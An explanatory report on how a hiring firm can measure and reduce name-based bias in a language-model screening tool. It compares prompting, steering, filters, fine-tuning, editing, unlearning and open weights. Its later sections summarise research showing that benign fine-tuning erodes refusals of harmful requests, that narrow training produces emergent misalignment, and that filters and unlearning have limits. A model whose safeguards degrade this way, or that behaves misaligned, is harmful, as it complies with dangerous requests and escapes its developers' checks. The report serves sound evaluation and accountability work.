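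Each domain has targets at three levels of detail. A target at the coarsest level might be to sound enthusiastic, and one at the middle level might be to do so by using celebratory emphasis. At the finest level, the answer must contain a particular expression, such as "hooray". Each level of each domain has eight targets, with 70 training questions and 30 test questions per target.

Another language model gave every answer three ratings from 0 to 4, for hitting the target, following the user's instruction, and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which a single low rating pulls down sharply. Ratings of 1, 4 and 4 have an ordinary average of 3 but a harmonic mean of 2. A method therefore scores low if it produces well-written text that misses the target or gibberish that hits it.

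Gemma-2-9B scored 0.81 with no control applied. The table shows its scores with prompting and with three steering methods. PCA and DiffMean calculate a direction from the activations, while RePS trains one on the examples.

| Method (Gemma-2-9B) | All levels | Coarsest level | Finest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 3.10 | about 3.0 | about 3.0 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.12 | about 3.0 | about 3.0 |
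| PCA | 1.11 | 1.67 | 0.05 |
| DiffMean | 1.98 | 2.76 | 0.07 |
| RePS | 2.56 | 2.94 | 1.72 |

The steering scores by level come from the paper's text. Averaging the domain scores in its main results table gives slightly higher ones (0.07, 0.09 and 1.92 at the finest level), but the pattern is the same. For broad traits, steering worked almost as well as prompting, but it mostly failed when the target was a specific expression. Stronger steering moved the output towards the target, but past a certain point the answers became less fluent and stopped following the user's instruction. A few examples in the prompt often helped with broad targets, but for specific expressions, more examples usually helped less and sometimes made the results worse.

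In this test, access to the model's internals gave no more control than a well-written prompt, so a practitioner with only text access was not at a disadvantage, at least for these targets. But the models are small, each test involved a single question and a single target, and the ratings come from a language model that may be biased. The targets are also matters of style, such as making a model say "hooray", which is very different from making it treat applicants equally.

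On hiring bias, the result was the opposite. Where prompts had proved unreliable, Karvonen and Marks succeeded by neutralising the signals for race and gender inside open models of up to 27 billion parameters. They did not push the model towards a trait, but moved every applicant to the same point along each direction. Leaving out a rescaling step, with *u* a direction of length 1 and *m* the midpoint between the two groups' averages, the edit is

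*v*′ = *v* + (*m* − *v*·*u*) *u*.

After the edit, *v*′·*u* equals *m* for every applicant, so this part of the signal no longer distinguishes the groups. Gaps between the groups stayed below 2.5 points in every setting. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two models and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma-3. Deleting the directions outright had damaged some models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

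The two studies may be compatible, because removing the influence of gender is a broad change and SteerEval's steering methods did best on broad targets. It is easy to prompt a model to use a particular word, but a prompt can't stop the model from processing a name in its input. Whether internal access matters seems to depend on the fault, so a firm that blames its lack of access for not fixing a fault should be able to cite evidence about that fault.

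### What filters can guarantee

An input filter can do something similar to this edit from outside the model by removing names from the input. In the study by Hoffstedde and colleagues, the filter replaced every name with a placeholder, but GPT-4o then refused 42% of the requests because the practitioner's placeholders conflicted with the developer's safety filter. Models can also become biased without seeing names. When Karvonen and Marks added a college affiliation to anonymised résumés, the models inferred race from it and became biased.

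Output filters also have a theoretical limit. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), Amer, Kinczel and Long call a filter that reads each output exact if it blocks every output that breaks a given rule and passes all others. They prove that if the model could produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always work out whether a text breaks it.

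An algorithm that correctly sorts every possible text can serve as an exact filter, and any exact filter is such an algorithm. If the rule is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, someone could list the exceptions and correct them, which would produce the algorithm that cannot exist.

A filter can perfectly enforce a ban on particular phrases, because whether a text contains them is decidable, but no filter can perfectly enforce a rule against false statements of arithmetic or against programs that would do something harmful when run. Amer and colleagues prove a similar result for messages that lead the recipient to do harm, but their proof assumes an idealised recipient that carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, so it doesn't cover persuading people.

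The result concerns how many mistakes are possible, not how often they occur, so a filter might still be right nearly all the time. If outputs have a maximum length, an exact filter exists in principle, although there may be no general method for building it. Actions are easier to control than meanings, because software that can observe and stop every action can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified action. For rules about meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate for a specified pattern of use and kind of attacker.

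The hiring firm's model returns a score, and a filter can guarantee that the score is a whole number from 0 to 100. The firm can also guarantee that its software sends no rejection until a person has approved it. But no filter that looks at one score at a time can detect the gap between groups, because the gap appears only when the firm compares many decisions.

Lowering the cut-off for everyone would change both groups' rates, but the name would still influence the scores. Setting a separate cut-off for each group could close the gap, but the firm would have to know each applicant's group and treat people differently because of it, which raises other legal problems.

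### Testing the hiring tool

Published bias tests are unlikely to answer the firm's question. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 practitioners who check language-model products for demeaning or unequal portrayals of social groups. All 12 had rejected public tests because they were not specific enough, and many had built their own. Most did not consider reliability, meaning whether a test gives similar results when repeated, in deciding which test to use. The firm's 1,000 pairs are already specific to its product. To make the results reliable as well, it could proceed as follows:

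1. Record the model version, the full prompt and the employer's settings, and decide in advance how small the gap must be.
2. Run the unchanged tool twice to see how many decisions differ by chance.
3. Change one control and run the same pairs again.
4. Try out different wordings on one set of pairs, then measure the best one on a fresh set. With 20 useless wordings and a 5% error rate, the chance that at least one appears to work is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰) if the tests are independent.
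5. Check that the tool still ranks qualified applicants highly, and count refusals.
6. Repeat the test with realistic settings, such as a limit of the top 10%, and after every model update.

Suppose the firm adds a new instruction to its system prompt. Group A's count stays at 300 out of 1,000, and group B's rises from 210 to 246. The ratio of the two rates rises from 0.70 to 0.82, and the gap shrinks from 9.0 percentage points to 5.4. Published studies suggest that an instruction alone would achieve less than this.

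If the firm treats the two groups as independent samples, the 95% interval for the remaining gap is

0.054 ± 1.96 × √(0.300 × 0.700/1000 + 0.246 × 0.754/1000) = 0.054 ± 0.039,

or about 1.5 to 9.3 points. The interval excludes zero, so a gap very probably remains. It is also wide, and running four times as many pairs would only halve it.

Each application has a twin, so the applications are not independent. With *n* pairs, of which *b* split in favour of group A and *c* in favour of group B, the standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. If *b* is 102 and *c* is 48, the interval narrows to about 3.0 to 7.8 points.

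The firm also has to show that the instruction caused the improvement. Group B's rate rose by 3.6 points, but treating the old and new runs as independent samples gives an interval from −0.1 to 7.3, which includes no change. A paired comparison can settle this, since both runs used the same 1,000 group B applications. If 60 of them gained a place and 24 lost one, McNemar's statistic is (36 − 1)²/84, or 14.6, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If 200 gained a place and 164 lost one, the totals are the same but the statistic is 3.4, below the usual threshold of 3.84. The firm therefore needs to keep the individual decisions as well as the totals.

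The combined shortlist has also grown from 510 to 546. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to raise the cut-off, which might change the gap again.

If the paired test confirms the improvement, the firm can claim to control part of the gap. Its own instruction removed 3.6 of the 9.0 points, or two fifths, for this model version and these settings. The firm can no longer say that only the developer can reduce the gap, and since it has tried only one instruction, it can't yet say that the remaining 5.4 points are beyond its control. The obvious next test is removing names, which worked well for Hoffstedde and colleagues. If a gap remains after that and several better instructions, the firm will have a much stronger case that closing it requires changing the weights. The firm would then still know that the added line helps, so selling the tool without it would be the firm's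 own decision.

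## Testing what fine-tuning can and cannot change

The hiring firm's new instruction raised the ratio of the two groups' shortlist rates to 0.82. Suppose that removing names barely raises it further, because the test pairs also differ in other signals such as clubs and colleges. The firm's next option is to change the model's weights.

To reduce the gap, the firm could fine-tune the model on pairs of matched applications, with the same target score for both applications in a pair. Training would move the model's scores closer to those targets. The firm has to keep these examples out of its test, or a good result might only mean that the model has memorised the answers.

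*Full fine-tuning* can change every weight. It produces a complete second copy of the model, and Google Cloud notes that it costs more to train and to run than the alternatives.

*Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is a square table of weights with *d* rows and *d* columns, the adapted table is

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*,

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns. With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, *W* holds about 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* together hold 131,072, or less than 1% as many. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the addition and get the original model back.

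The table compares these methods with two others, fact editing and unlearning, which aim at narrower changes.

| Method | Access it needs | Data and skill | What the developer can still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | The weights, or a host that offers it | Often hundreds of examples or more; training engineers and much computing power | Original training data and code |
| Low-rank adapter | The weights, or a host that offers it | Similar examples; far less computing power | Original training data and code |
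| Hosted fine-tuning | An account and the host's permission | Tens to hundreds of examples; little training skill, but good tests | The weights as well as the data and code |
| Fact editing | The weights | Old and new facts, with questions to test the effects; specialist skill | Original training data and code |
| Unlearning | The weights; for an exact result, the original training data too | Material to forget and material to keep; specialist skill | For approximate methods, the original training data and code |

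### Fine-tuning as a service

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* shows how little the customer of a hosted fine-tuning service controls. The customer uploads examples (Google advises at least 100 to 500) and can set the number of passes over them, the size of the adapter and a multiplier for how far each training step moves the weights. Google then runs the tuned model on its own cloud.

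The host also decides whether the customer may use the tuned model. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each tuned model in 13 categories, such as hate, violence and advice on illegal acts, and blocks it if too many answers in a category fail. Microsoft screens the training data as well. None of OpenAI's categories covers unequal scores for equally qualified applicants, so a hiring model with that flaw could still pass every check. OpenAI tells customers to run their own tests for their particular use.

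These checks can change while the customer's work stays the same. *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a dataset that had passed before but now failed with identical settings. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. This is only one customer's report, but that customer had no way to find the cause alone.

The fine-tuning service may also disappear. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down eight days later, along with all fine-tuned versions of them. A firm that had closed its hiring gap by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 would lose that fix and could not use the self-serve platform to repeat it on a newer model. A Google customer described a similar problem in the forum post *When will supervised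 fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*. The customer's tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro model was in production but due to shut down in June 2026, and Google did not yet offer tuning for its successors.

A firm can reduce this dependence by choosing a model with open weights. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* explains that Google also sells hosted fine-tuning for its open Gemma 4 models. If that service ends, a firm that has downloaded the weights can continue elsewhere.

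### Editing facts and unlearning

Direct editing aims to change one stored fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive, without further training on a large dataset. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that locate the weights associated with a fact and alter them. After a good edit, the model should give the new answer, still give it when someone rephrases the question, leave unrelated answers unchanged, and use the new fact in further reasoning.

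Ren and colleagues explain mathematically why edits tend to do more damage than their size suggests. An edit shifts the model's activations by some amount *c* along each of many directions. If *σ* measures the strength of the normal signal in a direction across *n* samples, the relative disturbance is

*R* = √*n* |*c*| / *σ*.

In the measured layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest signal was more than a million times the weakest, so a shift too small to matter in one direction can overwhelm the signal in another. The formula does not show that the weak directions matter for the model's answers. The experiments are stronger evidence. Edits consistently damaged the models' core abilities, and looking up the new facts in an external store worked better in every condition tested. *ALOE* (2026) also reports that three established editing methods lost almost all their effect on two Llama models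 after a long series of edits.

A practitioner who wants to correct facts therefore loses little by lacking access to the weights, since retrieval needs only text. Neither method suits the hiring gap, because it is a tendency across many decisions rather than a single fact.

Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data. Exact unlearning produces a model indistinguishable from one trained without the data. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) explains that this requires full retraining, which is impractical for large models. Approximate methods instead fine-tune the model to do worse on the unwanted material. Strong versions can damage related abilities or even reduce the output to gibberish, while cautious versions often remove only part of the material.

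It is also hard to confirm that a model has lost knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes deleting knowledge from suppressing the behaviour that reveals it, and a test of the model's answers may not show which has happened. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) cites evidence that "unlearned" knowledge can return after fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data. A customer could therefore undo a developer's repair by accident, and neither would know without repeating the developer's tests.

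Some evidence suggests that the developer is the right party to address bias. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) used a method called *BiasUnlearn* to reduce stereotyping in the base versions of Llama and Mistral. The same weight changes also worked when applied to the instruction-following versions, with little loss of ability. The paper concludes that bias becomes fixed during the original training, that ordinary fine-tuning cannot change it, and that one upstream repair could serve many products. The study measured stereotypes, not hiring decisions, so it does not show that the hiring firm's own fine-tuning would fail.

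### How a base model limits its fine-tuned versions

Hopkins and colleagues tested how much a fairness choice in a base model affects the models that others fine-tune from it. They used Waterbirds, a set of images of land and water birds against land or water backgrounds. The model had to identify the type of bird, and the background stood in for a sensitive attribute such as race or sex. Water birds on water made up 40% of the images and the other three combinations 20% each, so a model could gain accuracy by relying on the background.

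They trained each base model to minimise its classification error plus *α* times a penalty for unfairness, with *α* ranging from 0 to 25.6. The penalty used one of three definitions of fairness:

- demographic parity, under which the model gives a positive answer equally often for both groups (the hiring firm's comparison of shortlist rates is of this kind);
- equal false positive rates, under which it wrongly gives a positive answer equally often;
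- equalised odds, under which both the false and the true positive rates are equal.

They repeated the base training with 20 random starting points, then fine-tuned each base model with its own penalty and *α*. This produced more than 10,000 models. They plotted each model's accuracy against the remaining gap between groups and traced the edge of the plot, called the Pareto frontier. For each model on this frontier, no other model is both more accurate and fairer.

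Fine-tuning could undo the base model's fairness constraint. Whatever that constraint was, some fine-tuned versions had fairness gaps similar to those of versions built on unconstrained models. But stronger constraints worsened the available trade-offs, so a practitioner had to accept either lower accuracy or a larger gap. The definition of fairness used in the base model affected these trade-offs more than the definition used in fine-tuning. Using the same definition at both stages gave no consistent advantage.

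A fairness constraint imposed upstream made the later trade-off worse. Hopkins and colleagues warn against reading this as a case against fairness, because they expect other upstream choices, including imposing no constraint, to have similar effects.

Their theorem gives a reason for the pattern. It treats a model as a list of features, each multiplied by a weight and added up. The developer learns the features and the weights, and the practitioner can change only the weights. Suppose the developer trained the model so that its output hardly depends on one attribute. A practitioner who wants that dependence back needs large weights to amplify what little is left of it in the features. If the practitioner also wants the output not to depend on a second attribute, this puts a ceiling on the weights. In symbols,

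(*ε*ᵥ / *ε*ₚ) × *C*₅ ≤ ‖*r*‖ ≤ *η*ᵥ × *C*₆.

Here *ε*ₚ is the base model's dependence on the first attribute, and *ε*ᵥ and *η*ᵥ are the fine-tuned model's dependence on the first and second attributes. The norm ‖*r*‖ is the overall size of the practitioner's weights, and *C*₅ and *C*₆ stand for everything else.

An invented example with a single feature shows how the two limits can conflict. Suppose the developer suppressed graduation year because it reveals age, but the hiring firm wants to use it as a sign of experience. The feature changes by 0.02 for each year and by 0.05 when the name signals the other group. The firm needs a weight of 5 to make the score change by 0.10 per year, but the name then changes the score by 0.25. If the firm will let names change the score by no more than 0.10, the weight can be at most 2, and each year then changes the score by only 0.04.

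With many features, the firm could look for weights that make the effects of names cancel out. The theorem doesn't establish how often this is possible, because *C*₅ and *C*₆ depend on the features and the weights themselves. It shows that the upstream choice can restrict the practitioner, but not by how much.

The experiment also tested only one small vision model, ResNet18, on one bird dataset, and fine-tuning changed only the last layer. Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters can change the features themselves, so they might be less restricted. The base and fine-tuning data came from the same collection, whereas a hiring firm's data would differ from the developer's.

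Other studies disagree about how much bias passes downstream. The review *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) holds that bias tends to carry over and that upstream mitigation reduces it. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared many versions of CLIP, a model that links images and text, and found that the models' original bias was largely irrelevant after adaptation. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) notes that earlier work found no significant transfer through fine-tuning, but shows that bias can carry over when practitioners only prompt the model. Fine-tuning for fairness can also make a model less fair, as one method sometimes did in the medical image experiments of *SWiFT* (2025).

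The hiring firm therefore still has to measure its own ratio after fine-tuning, even if the developer says it has removed bias from the base model, because Hopkins and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can bring a gap back.

### Side effects on safeguards and behaviour

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the practitioner did not mean to change. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, warned early on that customisation was at odds with these safeguards. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 138 versions made by fine-tuning eight chat models on ordinary, harmless data. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, originally complied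 with 0.7% of harmful requests, while nine of its 15 adapter versions complied with 34% to 59%.

The type of data made a large difference. Among the seven models of standard design, 54 of the 63 adapters trained on general instructions crossed the 10-point line, compared with three of the 42 trained on a narrow task such as medical questions. The hiring firm's examples are closer to a narrow task, so its risk is probably lower. But all three narrow-task adapters that crossed the line came from one model and one set of maths problems, which hardly affected refusals in the other models. Results also varied by up to 26 points between runs that differed only in their random starting point. A good result for the same data on another model, or even in another run, may not carry over, so the firm has to test the exact version it plans to use.

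The fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, even though they refused the harmful ones less often. Cao and colleagues built a simple classifier that separated the two using the original models' activations, and it worked just as well on all 138 fine-tuned versions when they applied it at the end of the request.

Emergent misalignment is a separate problem: fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples produces bad behaviour on many unrelated subjects. Researchers have found it in several model families and sizes, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), but still disagree about the cause. The bad examples do not have to be malicious. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites earlier work in which maths problems with invalid solutions made a model more prone to malicious behaviour. It also cites evidence that general tests can miss the problem because it may appear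 only on prompts that resemble the training data. A hiring firm that trains on careless or mistaken scores should therefore include hiring prompts in its safety tests.

These results call for caution because Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. They also found that the quick recovery earlier studies had reported after a little good training largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length, which gives a firm less reason to expect an easy repair.

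Prevention may work better, but it needs more access to the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking certain directions in a model's activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. A customer of a hosted service cannot block directions this way, but the host could.

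The original model also affects the outcome. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could use a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward. So the practitioner's data may trigger a side effect that depends on the developer's model.

### Who answers for each change in the hiring tool

A practitioner who can modify a model takes on new responsibility without gaining full control. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* points out that those who modify a model may lack the information to find the risks they have added, and that the original developer cannot foresee every modification. EU law can also give the duties of a provider to someone who substantially modifies a model.

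In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose that the developer test the base model under general conditions and that whoever customises it test the result in its intended use. They also recommend keeping a copy of the base model. If a fault appears only in the customised version, they consider it reasonable to attribute it to the customisation.

Hacker and Holweg's test is useful, but it does not settle who is to blame. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, fine-tuning on the same maths problems weakened refusals in one model and hardly affected the others. A firm that picked the affected model would fail the test, although its data had no obvious defect. The firm would still be accountable for releasing the model without checking it.

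Suppose the hiring firm's developer sells fine-tuning and the firm uses it. Group A's count stays at 300 out of 1,000 and group B's rises from 246 to 279, so the ratio rises from 0.82 to 0.93. The firm also has 1,000 pairs of applicants in which experienced recruiters agreed on who was better qualified. The tool used to rank the better applicant higher in 81% of these pairs and now does so in 76%. If the firm treats the two runs as independent samples, the loss is

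0.050 ± 1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19/1000 + 0.76 × 0.24/1000) = 0.050 ± 0.036,

or about 1.4 to 8.6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. For group B's gain of 33 places, the firm again needs the paired test.

The loss of accuracy affects employers and well-qualified applicants from both groups. But if the recruiters' judgements reflected the bias that the firm is trying to remove, some of the "errors" may be corrections. Castleman, Shen and Metevier (2026) avoided this problem in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* by constructing résumés with a known order of merit. They found that many models could not consistently pick the better candidate, so 81% may not have been a good starting point either.

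A fairer model is not always less accurate. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) reports that a specialised hiring model gave fairer outcomes than general-purpose models and was more accurate, scoring 0.85 against 0.77 on a measure of how well a model ranks good matches above bad ones. The company that sells the model ran the comparison, so the result is open to some doubt.

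To investigate its own trade-off further, the firm can test a version saved partway through training, which some services keep (OpenAI keeps the last three), and fine-tune another developer's model on the same examples. Suppose the other model also started at 0.82 and 81%, and the results are as follows.

| Version | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First model, prompt only | 0.82 | 81% |
| First model, saved partway through fine-tuning | 0.89 | 79% |
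| First model, fully fine-tuned | 0.93 | 76% |
| Second model, fully fine-tuned | 0.93 | 80% |

The firm should answer for its choice among the first three versions, because it decides how much accuracy to give up and can tell employers about the loss. The second model shows that a ratio of 0.93 is possible without losing five points of accuracy. If repeated runs confirm the result, about four of those points are due to something about the first model or the way it responds to these examples. The first developer should then have to explain what it knows about the cause, but the firm would need a good reason to keep using that model.

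Accountability for the side effects of fine-tuning should be divided differently. Suppose the original model declined to apply an employer's request for "young, energetic" people, but the fine-tuned version applies it. The firm should run its full set of tests on both versions to catch this, and it should answer for the failure if it does not. The developer should be responsible for checking its general safeguards after every fine-tuning job it sells, because published research has made this risk foreseeable and the developer has tests and access that the firm lacks.

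Both parties need the original model to trace a fault like this. If the developer retires a hosted base model before someone complains, only the developer could have kept a copy of it.

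## How openness shifts control and responsibility

When a developer retires a hosted model, customers lose the version they tested, whereas a firm that has downloaded a model's weights can keep its version for as long as it likes. Whoever holds the weights has more control, which is an argument for giving them more of the responsibility.

### Degrees of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from models that only the developer can use to models whose every component is public. Greater openness makes outside audits easier but risks harder for the developer to control. The table adapts this scale to a practitioner's needs and gives hosted fine-tuning its own level.

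| Release | Practitioner can inspect | Practitioner can change | Practitioner can freeze a version | Practitioner can audit | Developer can still |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chat product | Answers | Its own requests and a few settings | No | A small sample of answers | Monitor, correct and withdraw |
| Hosted access | Answers | Prompts and surrounding software | Only while the developer offers it | Answers, with large automated tests | Monitor, correct and withdraw |
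| Hosted fine-tuning | Answers and training results | Weights, within the host's limits | Only until the host retires it | Answers before and after tuning | Monitor, correct, withdraw and refuse training jobs |
| Open weights | Weights and internal signals | The whole model | Yes, by keeping a copy | Answers and internal signals | Publish warnings and new versions |
| Weights, data and code | Training data and code as well | The training process as well, given enough computing power | Yes, by keeping a copy | Data and code as well | Publish warnings and new versions |

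A developer that hosts its model can log and limit requests and close a customer's account. Governments can also interrupt hosted access. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) mentions that US export controls temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. None of these measures affects a copy that a firm has already downloaded. Some developers approve each download, but Solaiman considers this unreliable because researchers pass weights to one another.

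The last two rows of the table are simplified, since a developer can release weights, data and training code separately. In the October 2026 list by Zingg and colleagues, the best-known open models, such as Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V4, come with weights only. Spain's ALIA adds the training code but not the data. OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and Switzerland's Apertus 1.5 include all three. Some data may be missing even in this last group. Nvidia, for example, left out Nemotron 3 data that it had no right to redistribute. A practitioner who reads that a model is "open" therefore has to check which parts are available.

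### Does responsibility move with the weights?

Lee, Kwon and Cha propose dividing accountability according to capabilities. On that principle, releasing a model's weights should shift much of the accountability from the developer to the firm using the model. The firm can then test, alter and freeze the model. The developer cannot see what the firm does with it, stop the firm or repair its copy, so it would be odd to blame the developer for failing to correct that copy. Zingg and colleagues point out that no established channel exists for sending patches to models already in use. A firm that runs the model offline may never hear about a new version, and a patch may not work on a copy that a firm has fine-tuned.

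A second argument concerns incentives. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) warns that making developers liable for a model's outputs, or requiring them to monitor all downstream use, could discourage open release. Since open models are usually more transparent than closed ones, the public might then know less about the models it uses. This risk is a reason to be careful about imposing liability, but it doesn't show that a developer is blameless in a particular case.

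The main objection is that the developer gave up control on purpose, knowing it could never recall the model. Zingg and colleagues conclude that developers must check a model's security before release, assuming that others will tamper with it. The same reasoning applies to bias. A developer that can't repair the hiring firm's copy later can still run matched-pair hiring tests before release and publish the results.

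Developers can also release a model gradually. OpenAI published its early language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and studied the risks between stages. This does not always work. Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different periods. After release, the developer has little control over what happens to each copy, so it should answer for less of what happens. The developer is still responsible for the condition of the model it chose to release and for telling users about serious faults it discovers later.

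### Access without ability

Many practitioners who can download a model still cannot modify it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between making a component available and making it accessible. Accessibility depends on resources (hardware and money), technical usability (such as workable interfaces) and utility (such as whether the model handles the user's language).

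Limited resources alone can keep a small firm from running or fine-tuning an open model. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 405 gigabytes at one byte each. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running it required at least eight Nvidia H100 chips. At early 2025 prices of about $25,000 each, eight chips cost $200,000 before servers and electricity. Full fine-tuning takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, which requires 41 chips at 80 gigabytes each and costs about $1 million. Low-rank adapters need far less memory, and some small models run on a personal computer, so the cost depends heavily on the model and the method.

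Releasing the weights removes only one of the four causes of limited modifiability, the lack of access. The practitioner may still lack a technique for modifying the model, the resources to do it, or permission.

But a firm doesn't need its own chips or engineers to benefit from open weights. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* notes that several companies host open models for customers. The firm can switch between them and ask an outside tester to examine the model's internals without the developer's permission.

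Testing the outputs is cheap. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If each application in the firm's test takes 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the 1,000 pairs cost $8 for input and $20 for output, or $28 in total.

A firm can also freeze a version fairly easily by keeping the weights, but an exact rerun may depend on the software, the hardware and the settings that control randomness, so the firm should record those too. A frozen model gradually becomes outdated, and the developer might not release the weights of its successor. Meta, for example, made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025 but kept those of its 2026 model, Muse Spark, closed.

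Repairs are harder, but the firm can hire someone to make them. Hugging Face, a site where people share models, has counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Many people can therefore modify an open model, although the count does not show how many could reduce hiring bias without causing new problems.

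Even a small practitioner with open weights should therefore answer for failing to freeze or test its version of the model. Whether it should also answer for failing to repair the model depends on what help it could reasonably have bought, and a firm that says it could not afford a repair should at least have asked for a quote.

### What full transparency leaves unverified

People who favour openness disagree about what responsibilities open developers have. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 75 registered participants from universities, companies, government and civil society. Small groups described the future they wanted in ten years and then proposed ways to reach it.

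Participants stressed that openness alone does not guarantee responsibility. They also wanted safeguards, proper evaluation, and the training and computing power people need to use open models. But their proposals conflicted. One proposal was for a "safe harbor for open developers", and another was for a "liability regime that holds developers accountable for foreseeable harms". Some participants opposed setting higher ethical standards for open models than for closed ones. Others thought openness should be compulsory, while one group would allow closed systems where they protect marginalised communities.

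The organisers chose not to seek consensus, and more than half the participants were academics, most of them based in the United States. The workshop shows where people who work on the subject disagree, but it can't show how openness affects behaviour.

Zingg and colleagues give a technical reason why openness is not enough. A user can often rebuild open-source software from its published code and compare the result with the distributed version bit for bit. Even someone who has all of a language model's data and code cannot do this, because training the same model twice usually produces different weights. Few organisations could afford to repeat the training anyway. The user therefore has to trust the developer that the published weights came from the published data.

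One possible remedy is to train the model inside protected hardware that signs a record of the code, data and resulting weights. The user would then have to trust the hardware maker instead of the developer. So far, researchers have demonstrated this only for small models and for fine-tuning.

Training data is also too large for anyone to inspect thoroughly, and some of it may come from another model. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that a model can inherit traits from the model that generated its training data. An open model could therefore pick up a hiring bias from a closed one without either developer noticing.

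Openness still makes some checks possible. A firm that runs its own copy knows that the model it tested is the one ranking applicants, whereas a developer that hosts the model could switch to another without telling the firm. If the training data is open, the firm can also search it for the questions from a public bias test. If they appear there, a good score on the test is weak evidence of fairness.

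Zingg and colleagues review earlier research, mainly on security, and conclude that lightweight repairs are unreliable. That conclusion may not apply equally to bias, since Karvonen and Marks greatly reduced hiring gaps by editing a model's internal signals, which open weights make possible.

### When an openness requirement backfires

Governments could try to give practitioners more control by requiring developers to open their models. Xu and colleagues examine how such a rule might affect prices. In their economic model, a practitioner adapts one developer's model in the first period, and a rival developer arrives in the second. Opening the first developer's model makes it cheaper to adapt, but the published material also lowers the cost of adapting the rival's model. The experience the practitioner gains, however, helps only with the first model.

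Let *η* be the first model's openness, *r* the practitioner's revenue per unit of use, *w* the developer's fee and *c* the cost of adaptation. The practitioner's effort in the first period is

*Q*₁ = (1 + *η*)(*r* − *w*) / 2*c*.

If both developers then offer the same terms, the practitioner stays with the first one when *kQ*₁ ≥ *η*, where *k* measures how much its experience helps.

The paper's example uses *r* = 5, *c* = 1, a choice of fees between 0.5 and 2.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5. If *k* is 0.26, the developer earns most by charging 0.5 and setting openness at 1.41, which is just low enough to keep the practitioner. If a law required openness of 1.5, the practitioner would leave in the second period, because *kQ*₁ would be only 1.46 even at the low fee. The developer would then gain nothing by keeping its fee low and would raise it to 2.5.

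The practitioner's effort falls from 5.42 to 3.13 in the first period and rises only from 13.55 to 14.06 in the second, so the practitioner does less adaptation overall despite having more freedom to adapt the AI model. Adaptation here includes writing prompts and improving the product as well as changing weights. Total welfare, which combines the three firms' profits and the benefit to users, falls by about 3%, from 158.7 to 154.2.

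With these constants, the requirement lowers welfare only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range the model covers. Below that, it raises welfare or leaves it unchanged. Xu and colleagues also found that the loss can disappear if experience with one model helps with another. They assume that the developer sets the price of the hosted service, but other companies could host the same open weights and charge less. Their result is a good reason to consider price changes before requiring openness, but it is a weak argument against open models in general.

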